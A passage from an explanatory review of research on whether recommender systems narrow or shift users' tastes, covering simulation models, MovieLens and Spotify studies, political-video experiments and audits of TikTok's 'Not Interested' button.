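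The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that software built to maximise clicks will change users' tastes as a way of getting more clicks. Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes his claim that the solution to that task is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The Optimal Oracle comes closest to what Russell describes, because it picks items by how fast they change the user's interests. Jiang and colleagues say that it also maximises clicks in the long run, but their results show interest in some of its items plunging, and a user who has come to hate an item won't click on it. The other rules aren't designed to change tastes, but they still drive them to extremes, because they show items the user is likely to click on and those clicks push the user's tastes further.

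### Accuracy, noise and new items

In this model, better predictions speed up the drift. The Oracle predicts without error, so it shows the items the user is most likely to click on, and each click raises interest further. A less accurate system sometimes shows items the user skips.

Large errors in the Oracle's rankings slowed the drift, as expected, but when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise, interests drifted faster than with none. The reason resembles lock-in. Suppose two items compete for the last of the five places, one with an interest of 0.95 and a δ of 0.002, the other with an interest of 0.80 and a δ of 0.009. Without noise, the Oracle always shows the first, and interest in the second stays at 0.80 because it can't change until the item is shown. With noise, the system sometimes shows the second item, and because interest in it grows about four times as fast, it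 soon overtakes the first.

When tastes shift with exposure, exploration has a drawback that it doesn't have when tastes are fixed. It helps the system find what the user likes, but the same search also leads the system to what the user can most easily become hooked on.

A larger fixed pool of items sped up the drift under both oracles, which had more fast-growing items to choose from, but slowed it under the other three rules. The drift slowed most under upper confidence bounds, because that rule tries every item once before repeating any. With 10,000 items shown five at a time, trying each one once takes 2,000 steps.

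Jiang and colleagues then let the pool grow during runs of 10,000 steps, or 50,000 showings. The middle column below follows from their growth formula.

| Pool | Average showings per item | Rules under which the drift stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 items | 500 | None |
| Growing ever more slowly, to 600 | 83 | Random choice and, nearly, upper confidence bounds |
| Growing by five items a step, to 50,100 | 1 | Random choice, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling |

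A steady supply of new items can stop the drift because no item has to appear often enough to change the user much. It did not stop the drift under either oracle, because an oracle shows a new item only if it ranks above the old ones.

This remedy may be hard for a video platform to apply, even though it receives new uploads all the time. The "items" in the model can also be whole categories, and the model treats them as unrelated. If a user is interested in football in general and not in one particular clip, a thousand new football clips add nothing to the pool. The platform would need new categories, which arrive far more slowly than new videos.

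### Facebook's version and its live test

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to the same assumption because, in real recommenders, an answer about one item changes the predictions for similar ones. They also point out that the DeepMind proofs assume the system will show an item forever and leave out how it chooses what to show.

Their own model, developed at Facebook, describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. The system combines the two lists into a score, then converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. It shows high-scoring items more often. The user's true chance of liking an item equals that prediction plus a shift in the same direction. With the sensitivity used in most of the simulations, a score of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62% but a true chance of 79%. The system raises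 its score to match, and the true chance rises again. The gap shrinks to half a percentage point at a score of 2 but never reaches zero.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process never stabilises as long as the items are varied enough. They call this preference amplification. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the chance of liking an item moved towards 100% if its score was positive and towards zero if negative. Even when one type made up only 0.1% of 100,000 artificial items, a user with some initial leaning towards it received more and more of it.

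They also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommendations. It covered people for whom mildly sexual videos that broke no rules had made up, on average, over 25% of what they saw during a week. The system multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1 for one group of 37,000 people and left the scores unchanged for a second group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

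Kalimeris and colleagues conclude that echo chambers can make for a bad experience and that countering them helps. The test supports the remedy, but it offers little support for the model and may even count against it. If these people had come to love such videos, taking them away should have reduced their activity. Their activity rose instead, which suggests that the system had overestimated their interest or that they were bored. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), mentions both that the system may give too much weight to some interactions and that a user's preferences may have drifted. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. People might also enjoy watching borderline videos without publicly liking or commenting on them.

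### Can interest grow without limit?

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticise both models. They consider unlimited interest in one kind of content implausible. Jiang and colleagues partly answer this by showing that their results carry over to a scale with fixed ends, where interest approaches an end instead of infinity. But the user still eventually clicks on the same few things with near certainty, and Curmei and colleagues doubt that real people behave like this.

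Their objection to the Facebook model is more serious. The model derives the user's true taste from the system's prediction, so revising the prediction changes what the user likes, even for a video the user has never seen. In reality, a prediction can affect people only through what the system shows them.

Exposure can shift taste by a limited amount. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a reader's opinion as a number between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the reader's original view, current view and latest article. If the original view and the article have equal weight, a reader who starts at 0.2 and sees only positive articles (+1) will settle at 0.6, and the chance of clicking on such an article will rise from 60% to 80%. The reader becomes more extreme, but the original view keeps the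 opinion from reaching +1. More random recommendations made opinions less extreme in this model but drew fewer clicks.

Curmei and colleagues also built a recommender to keep pushing a simulated user's taste in whatever direction it last moved. This recommender achieved higher engagement and higher entropy than a standard rule that balances the two, so a varied feed does not prove that a system has not influenced its user's taste.

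### Measuring whether exposure changes taste

Psychologists have found that exposure can either reinforce a preference or cause boredom. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, people rated the proportions of invented products, and each additional showing raised their ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. At that rate, a rating would climb from the bottom of the scale to the top in 30 showings, so the effect has to level off. In another experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the 10-second mark and the one-minute mark.

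Findings of reinforcement and fatigue may conflict partly because researchers ask for ratings at different times. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that studies finding reinforcement usually show things first and collect ratings afterwards, while studies finding fatigue ask for a rating each time they show something. A recommender also collects feedback each time it shows something.

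Data from the music service Deezer show the two effects one after the other. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) followed 125,000 users who encountered a song from a newly released album at least 40 times within two months. The chance that they played it for 30 seconds or more rose at first, peaked at about the twelfth encounter and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most listeners already knew, it only declined. In the fitted curve for new releases, the chance rose by less than one percentage point and later fell by about five. These users were mostly fans, and they presumably chose many of the encounters themselves, so the figures don't isolate the effect of recommendations. Still, the pattern is very different from interest that keeps reinforcing itself over thousands of showings.

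In a later Deezer study, *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues warn against reading a high play count as strong interest. Someone's interest in a song they have played twice may not have peaked yet, and a song they played constantly months ago may bore them now. Recommendations improved when the researchers took this uncertainty into account.

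Boredom and reinforcement may also depend on the person. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had two groups read the same 50 newspaper comics from five series. One group rotated through the series, and the other read ten comics from one series before moving to the next. If tastes were fixed, the groups' average ratings should have matched, but they differed for three of the five series. The largest difference was 0.57 points on a nine-point scale, in favour of rotation. Occasional comics readers preferred rotation for every series, but daily readers preferred repetition. These subgroups had only about 20 people each, and sessions lasted under half an hour, so the results only hint at what people enjoy in the moment and are weaker evidence about lasting taste.

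The best evidence of a lasting change concerns political attitudes. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people used to the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved a small distance, 0.12 standard deviations, towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow.

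So what a feed shows can change what people think, and the change can outlast the feed. This differs from the loop in the DeepMind model, where the system amplifies each user's own leanings. X's algorithm promoted conservative content, and neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed measurably.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the main obstacle to testing their model is that nobody can observe interest directly. A click rate can rise because the user's taste has changed, or because the system has found something the user would have liked all along.

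In a field experiment, a large short-video platform tried to discourage late-night viewing by boosting short videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and that the effect on engagement lasted for weeks after the boost ended. A model in which exposure increases interest would predict this, but Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the campaign forced it to explore. After the campaign, recommendations shifted towards related content.

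On that reading, the users' taste never changed, and the platform had accidentally ended a case of premature narrowing. This is plausible, but platform logs record only behaviour, so they can't rule out that some users acquired the interest that week. Even the users might not know which happened. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it? (2026)* shows mathematically that people who are still discovering fixed preferences can look as if their preferences are shifting. The DeepMind model can't represent such people, because its user has a definite interest in every item from the start, including items the system has never shown.

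## Evidence from films, shopping, music and political videos

People who are still finding out what they like may settle into a narrower range even without recommendations. So to show that recommendations cause narrowing, researchers would ideally compare people's choices with what the same people would have chosen without recommendations. Nobody can observe that, so some studies compare people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them, others compare the same people at two dates, and others compare two algorithms. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions even when every measurement is correct.

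### Followers and ignorers on MovieLens

GroupLens at the University of Minnesota runs MovieLens, a website where people rate films and get suggestions based on other users' ratings. In *Exploring the filter bubble*, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) used the site's records to track how varied each person's films were. As far as they knew, nobody had measured the filter bubble this way before.

Their measure uses the tags that users attach to films. A data set called the tag genome scores how well each of 1,128 tags fits each film. Films with similar scores are close together, and a set of films is diverse if the average distance between them is large. Unlike entropy, this measure reflects that a heist film has more in common with a crime drama than with a musical.

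GroupLens (2014) explained the method in a blog post. The researchers discarded each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens picks those films to learn about new users, and the next three months of ratings, when people may still be rating films they saw before they joined. They divided the rest of each history into blocks of ten ratings and compared the beginning with the end. The "Following Group" had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and the "Ignoring Group" had never taken any.

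MovieLens's recommendations became slightly narrower over time. The films people rated also became more alike, but less so among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Those who followed them also gave their films higher ratings. GroupLens concluded that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences" and that recommendations can slow it down.

The narrowing among users who ignored MovieLens's suggestions matters because those suggestions can hardly have caused it. But it doesn't prove that these users' tastes narrowed. Someone rating films from memory might start with famous films of every kind and end with the lesser works of a favourite director.

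The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because users sorted themselves into them. Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), reports that people with different personalities want different amounts of variety. Curious viewers may be more willing to take suggestions, and might have kept watching a wider range of films without them. The dissertation also reports that followers received more varied recommendations than ignorers. A feedback loop could have widened the range, since an unusual film adds something new to the record the software uses for its next suggestions, but curiosity would also explain the difference.

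Shopping data gave a different result. Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, applied the same division to an online shopping platform and measured the variety of the products it recommended. Across all users, the score fell from 1.0960 to 1.0937, a drop that is statistically very clear but amounts to only 0.2%. The followers' recommendations narrowed, while the change among the ignorers was small enough to be due to chance. Ge and colleagues suggest that a film site can keep filling its lists with niche films, which slows the narrowing.

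### A greedy rule in the viewer's head

*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why people narrow their choices on their own. The viewer in the model chooses films by the greedy rule but also generalises from one film to others, so enjoying the action film *John Wick* raises expectations of its sequel a lot and of an unrelated film only a little.

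Suppose a viewer expects an enjoyment of 0 from every film, with a variance of 1 representing their uncertainty. Their enjoyment of one film has a correlation of 0.5 with their enjoyment of a similar film, and 0.25 with their enjoyment of a more distant one. The viewer watches the first film and finds that their enjoyment is either +0.5 or −0.5.

| Next film | Expected enjoyment after a good first film | Expected enjoyment after a bad first film | Remaining variance |
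|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Different | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.94 |

The viewer chooses the film with the highest value of

expected enjoyment − ½ × γ × variance

where γ is the viewer's dislike of risk. After a good first film, the similar film has both the higher expected enjoyment and the lower uncertainty, so every viewer stays close to what they know. After a bad one, a viewer who doesn't mind risk tries something different. A cautious viewer may not. If γ is 2, the similar film scores −1.00 and the different one −1.06, so the viewer picks another film of a kind that has just disappointed them, because at least they know what to expect. This happens whenever γ is above 4/3.

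In the full simulation, each user makes 20 choices from 200 items arranged in a circle, with similar items next to each other. Without recommendations, successive choices get closer together. This narrowing disappears if trying one item reveals nothing about its neighbours.

Recommendations help by giving users information about items they have never tried. In the model, an item's value to a user is the sum of a personal part and a part that everyone shares. The recommender gets the shared part from other people's experience, so it can direct a fan of action films to a comedy that is worth seeing, even though it is unlike what they usually watch. Users who get this information choose a wider range of items and enjoy their choices more than users who don't.

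However, users who choose a wider range of items don't always enjoy them more. Among users who don't mind risk and get no recommendations, those who chose the most varied items tend to have enjoyed them least, because these users jump to a distant part of the circle after a disappointment. Variety and enjoyment rise together only among cautious users who get recommendations.

In the model, an accurate recommendation can also be useless. Someone who has just loved *John Wick* will very probably enjoy the sequel, and the software would score well for predicting that, but the viewer already knew it. Aridor and colleagues would judge a recommendation by how much it improves on what the person would have chosen anyway.

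This is a convincing explanation of how premature narrowing can start with the person rather than the software. But Aridor and colleagues designed the model to explain the MovieLens result, so its agreement with that result is not independent evidence. They also gave the recommender perfect information from the start about the part of each item's value that is common to all users. A real system has to learn from yes-or-no answers and can get stuck in the ways the greedy music service did.

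### Wider individuals, a more uniform crowd

In the same model, recommendations make users more alike. Aridor and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two people have both consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each watched 20 films, with four in common, the index is 4/36, or 11%. The index was highest with recommendations and lowest without them.

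Without recommendations, users explore different parts of the catalogue. The recommender shows all of them the same widely liked items, so each person chooses from a wider range, but their choices become more alike. Some of this overlap benefits users. When Aridor and colleagues gave users perfect information about their own tastes, those users' choices still overlapped more than the choices of users without recommendations, because people had been missing items that almost everyone enjoys.

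Each person's consumption can become more varied while total consumption becomes less varied, which researchers call the diversity paradox. If one listener moves from only jazz to half jazz and half pop, and another moves from only metal to half metal and half pop, both have a wider range, but they now have pop in common. With many such listeners, half of all listening would be pop.

Spotify data don't fit this pattern. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes an observational study in which listening was more varied when people chose what to play than when algorithms chose. People may listen in these two ways for different purposes, so the comparison can't show that the algorithm caused the difference.

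Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment on Spotify, reported by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. They found that more personalised recommendations increased how much people consumed but reduced the variety of what each person consumed. The recommendations also made users less alike. Aridor and colleagues found the opposite effects on both individual variety and similarity between users.

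The results differ largely because the studies made different comparisons. Aridor and colleagues compared recommendations with none, while the Spotify researchers compared more personalised recommendations with less personalised ones. A less personalised list shows different people more of the same things, so personalising it makes what they see less alike. A recommender could therefore give people a wider range than they would have without one, but a narrower range than a less personalised recommender would.

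The Spotify experiment also changed what people looked for outside the recommendations. The users may have acquired new tastes or discovered ones they already had. Holtz and colleagues warn that the loss of variety could cost the company money by making users more likely to leave.

### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that the paradox comes largely from looking at a single moment. They used real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. They fitted eight recommendation algorithms to the first six months of data, then simulated the next two years, retraining the algorithms every month.

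Each time a simulated user picks an item, they have a fixed chance of taking it from the software's list of 20 suggestions, and otherwise they choose for themselves. The researchers call this chance the adoption rate and tested values from 0 to 100%.

They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 as a single item dominates, so a higher Gini means less diversity. A listener who plays four artists ten times each has a Gini of 0, while a listener who plays one artist 37 times and the other three once each has a Gini of 0.68.

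At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had much lower individual Ginis, so their listening was more evenly spread. On Amazon the effect was mild. Collective diversity, calculated from everyone's consumption together, mostly fell on Amazon. With one algorithm, SpectralCF, the collective Gini rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% under this algorithm increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

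Amazon shoppers also became more alike. Under three of the algorithms, their average Jaccard index more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption. On Last.fm, the index rose by at most 15%. One algorithm, which recommends items similar to those a user already has, brought new listeners to niche artists on Last.fm.

Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate constant and followed users from month to month. Individual diversity fell in both data sets at every rate, though the rate affected the level at which it started.

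Invented numbers show how both findings can be true.

| Individual Gini | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rarely follow recommendations | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Users who mostly follow them | 0.30 | 0.45 |

In the last month, the followers' consumption was more varied than the other group's, but both groups' consumption had become less varied over time. A company that reported only the last month's comparison could claim to broaden its users' tastes while consumption in both groups narrowed.

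Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in calling the gain in the snapshot illusory. In the table, the followers are better off in both months, and the decline is the same for everyone. The decline in the simulation also occurs when no one follows the software, so the recommendations can't be its only cause. This resembles the MovieLens finding that people who ignored recommendations also narrowed their range of films.

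Part of the decline may come from how diversity is measured. The individual Gini covers only the items a person has already consumed, so it measures how evenly they divide their attention rather than how many things they try. If a listener has played two artists 20 times each and then tries eight new ones once each, their Gini rises from 0 to 0.63. That counts as a large loss of diversity, even though the listener has now heard ten artists instead of two.

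The Gini can also rise over time when a user's taste stays constant. If someone always divides their listening 50/30/20 among three artists, their Gini is 0 after one play of each and approaches 0.2 as the plays add up. The definition covers the user's whole history, so a similar effect probably contributes to the monthly curves.

The snapshot has a similar weakness. On Last.fm, users given SpectralCF recommendations ended up spreading their listening more evenly across artists, but hardly any artist gained new listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves say that these users were redistributing their attention among artists they already played rather than exploring.

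Other results depend on how the simulated users choose. When they choose for themselves, 40% of their options are items popular with everyone, 40% are items they have often consumed before, and 20% are random items new to them, so repetition is built in. When they follow the software, they pick from its list in proportion to its scores, so they never turn down the whole list or tell the software that it has misjudged them. The simulation shows what follows from these assumptions, but it doesn't test whether real shoppers behave this way or like what they get. The Amazon records don't show how people shop without recommendations either, because Amazon was already recommending products when the shoppers made their purchases.

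### Slanted videos and political attitudes

People who listen narrowly may miss a few songs they would have loved. People worry more about politics, where a narrow feed might push viewers towards extreme opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 American participants.

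The first three experiments used a website built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch. After an opening video, they chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. They had to watch at least 30 seconds of each. Then they answered the questions again.

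The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of two algorithms. The slanted algorithm offered three videos on the same side as the last video and one on the other side, while the balanced one offered two from each side. Participants who leaned left or right on the issue started with a video they would agree with. Moderates started with a liberal or conservative video, chosen at random.

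Compared with the balanced algorithm, the slanted one raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer under the slanted algorithm. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

Attitudes barely changed. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their experiments were large enough to reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. There were only two clear effects on policy attitudes, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to about one person in six moving one step on every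 five-point question. There was practically no effect on trust in the media or hostility between the parties.

The opening video had more influence than the algorithm. Under the slanted algorithm, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This shows that the questions could detect a change in attitudes.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect, although moderates again moved slightly towards the side they had watched. Liu and colleagues found no such escalation in YouTube's own recommendations, where extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

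These results are strong evidence against the idea that an hour on YouTube radicalises the average viewer. They are weaker evidence that filter bubbles are harmless, because the two algorithms gave people very similar sessions. Participants made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points means the slanted algorithm changed, on average, between a quarter and a half of one video per person.

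### What a short session leaves untested

Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some experiments with videos of about a minute did change opinions on immigration and welfare. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of daily use.

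A shift of 0.005 per session would be far too small for these experiments to detect, but a hundred such shifts would move someone across half the scale if they added up without fading. A shift that wore off by the next morning would hardly matter, and data from a single session cannot show whether the shift lasts.

Averages can also hide a large change in a small group. If 1% of viewers moved by half the scale and nobody else changed, the average would again shift by just 0.005. Liu and colleagues looked for differences by age, education, interest in politics and use of YouTube and found none, but acknowledge they could have missed a small, very susceptible group.

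The website's recommendations also ignored personal history. They came from YouTube's records of which videos lead to which, so two people who had just watched the same video under the same algorithm drew on the same network of suggestions. The experiments therefore tested the effect of a slanted selection, not the full feedback loop. There is some evidence that this loop is weaker on YouTube than many people fear. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Hosseinmardi and others in which automated accounts imitated viewers of extreme content and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon changed to match the new behaviour.

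Longer experiments with real users have mostly found small effects or none. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and others made news consumption more balanced in an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, but found no detectable change in attitudes. In a large Facebook experiment published in 2023, Nyhan and others found that posts from like-minded sources were common but not polarising. However, other researchers report that algorithms or social media do polarise people. Bail and others also found in an experiment that showing people opposing views can make them more polarised, so a more varied feed won't necessarily reduce polarisation.

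The seven-week experiment on X moved policy views slightly to the right, making it the clearest exception among the longer tests. But it measured the effect of everything the algorithm promoted, not just the effect of narrowness. Part of that effect probably came from the accounts people kept following, which a 23-minute session can't reproduce.

None of these experiments allowed the supply of videos to change. On a real platform, creators notice which videos the algorithm promotes and make more like them. If slanted videos do well, there will be more of them for everyone, including people whose feeds are balanced. An experiment that assigns different feeds to different users can't detect this, because all the users choose from the same pool of videos.

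## TikTok's feed and its "Not Interested" button

The website in the slanted-video experiments did not use each person's viewing history. TikTok relies heavily on that history to fill its main feed, the For You page, so researchers can study the full feedback loop there. Users can also reject a video with the "Not Interested" button, which appears when they hold a finger on the video or open the share menu. Kaplan and colleagues tested how quickly the feed fills up with one topic and how well a user can then get rid of it.

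### Accounts with the same past

The researchers used sock puppets, which are accounts operated by software that follows fixed rules. Earlier audits mostly ran them on TikTok's website. About two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, so this team ran the mobile app on simulated phones. Each account had one topic: cooking, fitness or sports betting. A language model read each video's description, hashtags and uploader profile and decided whether the video was on topic. Its answers matched the majority view of four human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. But it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real cooking shares are probably higher than reported.

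To test how skipping changes a feed, Kaplan and colleagues copied TikTok accounts. They recorded what an account had watched and skipped on the For You page, then gave new accounts the same history. In a check with cooking videos, four copies had feeds statistically indistinguishable from the original's, with far more cooking than three accounts without a history. Since copies start from the same point, researchers can have one skip videos while another keeps watching, then compare their feeds to estimate the effect of skipping. Zhao and colleagues lacked this control when they reversed their agents' behaviour on Bilibili and Douyin.

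Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

- **Learning.** An account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything.
- **Rejection.** Four copies of the first account rejected the topic. Two skipped the on-topic videos, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested".
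- **Return.** One copy of each pair kept rejecting the topic, while the other watched on-topic videos without objecting.

The researchers completed five runs for each topic, or 15 in all.

### How fast the feed narrowed

In the learning phase, cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for the account that watched them and 8.5% for the baseline account. Sports betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each for the baseline account. Betting videos were about 30 times as common for the account that had shown an interest in them as for the baseline account.

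The 25 videos from search gave TikTok strong evidence of the interest before the count began. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how long the system takes to detect an interest from activity in the feed itself. In the summer of 2024, they ran 42 accounts set up to favor gaming, food or both. Each account liked and rewatched matching videos and followed their creators. The share of matching videos began to rise after an average of 66 videos for the gaming accounts and 140 for the food accounts. The researchers estimate that 200 videos take about an hour and a half to watch.

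Most of these accounts ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos. Gaming made up 67% of the feed for the gaming accounts, and food made up 52% for the food accounts. These shares are higher than in the Northeastern audit, probably in part because the accounts sent stronger signals for longer. Even so, about a third of the gaming accounts' feed was unrelated to gaming, whereas a strictly greedy system that had identified the interest would have shown almost only gaming videos.

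The single-topic accounts were designed to have no undiscovered interests, so their results don't show premature narrowing. The accounts with two interests responded to gaming and food in exactly the same way, yet Baumann and colleagues estimate that their feeds settled at 49% gaming and 18% food. A shortage of food videos can't easily explain this gap, since accounts interested only in food received almost three times as large a share of them. The researchers suggest that gaming may be easier for TikTok to classify. Another possibility is that the system detected the gaming interest first and then searched less for a second one. The greedy rule would eventually drop one of two equally liked options altogether. TikTok kept showing both topics, but a person who loved them equally would have seen far less food than gaming.

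### Skipping and pressing the button

Before the main runs, Kaplan and colleagues tested rejection on a single topic, cooking, with two copied accounts for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", which was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Compared with continued watching, pressing the button cut cooking's share by 84% and skipping cut it by 48%.

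The fair comparison for the button's result is 30.5%, not the 44.5% from the learning phase, because the copies inherited the 200 videos from the feed but not the 25 from search, and so may have started with a weaker interest on record. The button's effect is also more impressive than it looks, because those accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it. Pressing the button outweighed the watching, which normally brings more similar videos.

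The effect of skipping suggests that TikTok doesn't weight all of a person's answers equally. Suppose an account has watched 89 cooking videos, as in the learning phase, and then skips 32, which is 16% of 200. It has still accepted 89 of 121 cooking videos, or 74%. But the topic's share fell by about half, so the system probably gives more weight to recent answers or counts a skip more heavily than a watch.

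Data from real users suggest that a skip counts for less than a watch. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) presents a Washington Post analysis of the viewing histories of nearly 900 Americans. For each video, the Post compared the number of videos on the same topic among the previous 50 and the next 50. By this measure, undoing the effect of watching one full video took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 skips for mental health.

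TikTok called the method incomplete, and the analysis can't separate the effect of a skip from whatever else the person was doing at the time. But the difference between topics is plausible. People may want to engage with mental health content only sometimes, which a single acceptance rate can't capture, and the computer scientist Laura Edelson suggested that this may be why the topic is hard to remove.

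Pressing the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 main runs (three of five for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for betting). In the other five, skipping worked about as well. The button is therefore usually the better choice, though users don't always find it effective. One woman told the Post that it no longer seemed to stop videos about her obsessive compulsive disorder. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants said they had marked posts as "Not interested", more than had used any other kind of explicit feedback. One of them found that this removed closely related posts but not loosely related ones.

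Kaplan and colleagues point out that such complaints are compatible with their results, since a reduction can be statistically clear but smaller than a user expects. Records from real users can't easily settle the matter because, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025), the archive that TikTok lets people download leaves out "Not Interested" presses.

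### When the accounts watched again

In the return phase, the accounts that had skipped the topic began to watch it. The accounts that had used the button were already watching the videos before pressing it, so they just stopped pressing it. The researchers counted a relapse when one of these accounts received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which was still rejecting the topic.

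| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) describes this as topics coming back within minutes after users stop pressing the button. But the audited accounts also watched every on-topic video they received. Many people would stop pressing because the topic had mostly gone, and would skip the occasional video that still appeared. No account in the audit did this, so the relapse figures don't apply to those people.

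Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told the university's news service that a button that doesn't work as promised is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. TikTok did not respond to the news service's request for comment. The audit only partly supports this criticism, because the button generally worked while the accounts kept pressing it. Whether it failed after they stopped depends on whether "Not Interested" is meant to apply temporarily or permanently.

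The relapses don't show whether TikTok forgets a rejected interest or keeps it on record and suppresses it while the rejections continue. A forgotten topic should return only as fast as it would appear for a new user who started watching it, while a suppressed one should return faster. To test this, the audit would have needed a new account that began watching the topic during the return phase. Its baseline accounts skipped everything, and its accounts in the learning phase had a head start from search, so neither could fill that role.

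The results suggest that TikTok treats a rejection as evidence that later behaviour can outweigh, rather than as a permanent instruction. If recent answers count most, rejecting a topic can remove it and watching it again can bring it back. This suits someone who tires of cooking videos for a month and then wants them back. But someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a betting video in a weak moment gives the system the same yes, and could be harmed when the topic returns.

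Pressing the button may have led to fewer relapses because the system stores that signal for longer. It may also have left too few videos on the topic for the accounts to show renewed interest. If cooking makes up 5% of a feed, an account has only about ten chances in 200 videos to do so. The greedy music service had a more extreme version of this problem. Betting relapsed least, but its rarity may not explain why, since fitness was equally rare in the baseline feed and relapsed in four of five runs after skipping.

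Five runs per topic are too few to be confident about such differences. If seven of the ten cooking accounts would have relapsed regardless of how they rejected the topic, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as five and two about one time in six. The same calculation applies to the gap between cooking and betting after skipping. Across all topics, chance would produce a gap at least as large as eleven against five about one time in fifteen, if the runs are treated as independent.

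The count of relapses also doesn't show how large they were. If the account that kept rejecting cooking saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, its twin would need to see at least 25 to count as having relapsed under the researchers' 99% significance test. A twin that saw 24 would not count, although it saw more than twice as many cooking videos.

The test accounts also had no other interests. Kaplan and colleagues note that a real user who rejects one topic may find another they enjoy, and watching it would give TikTok something else to show. The audit may therefore exaggerate how easily an old topic returns. It may also exaggerate the reductions in the rejection phase, because the accounts rejected the topic more persistently than most people would.

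### How much of a real feed follows known interests

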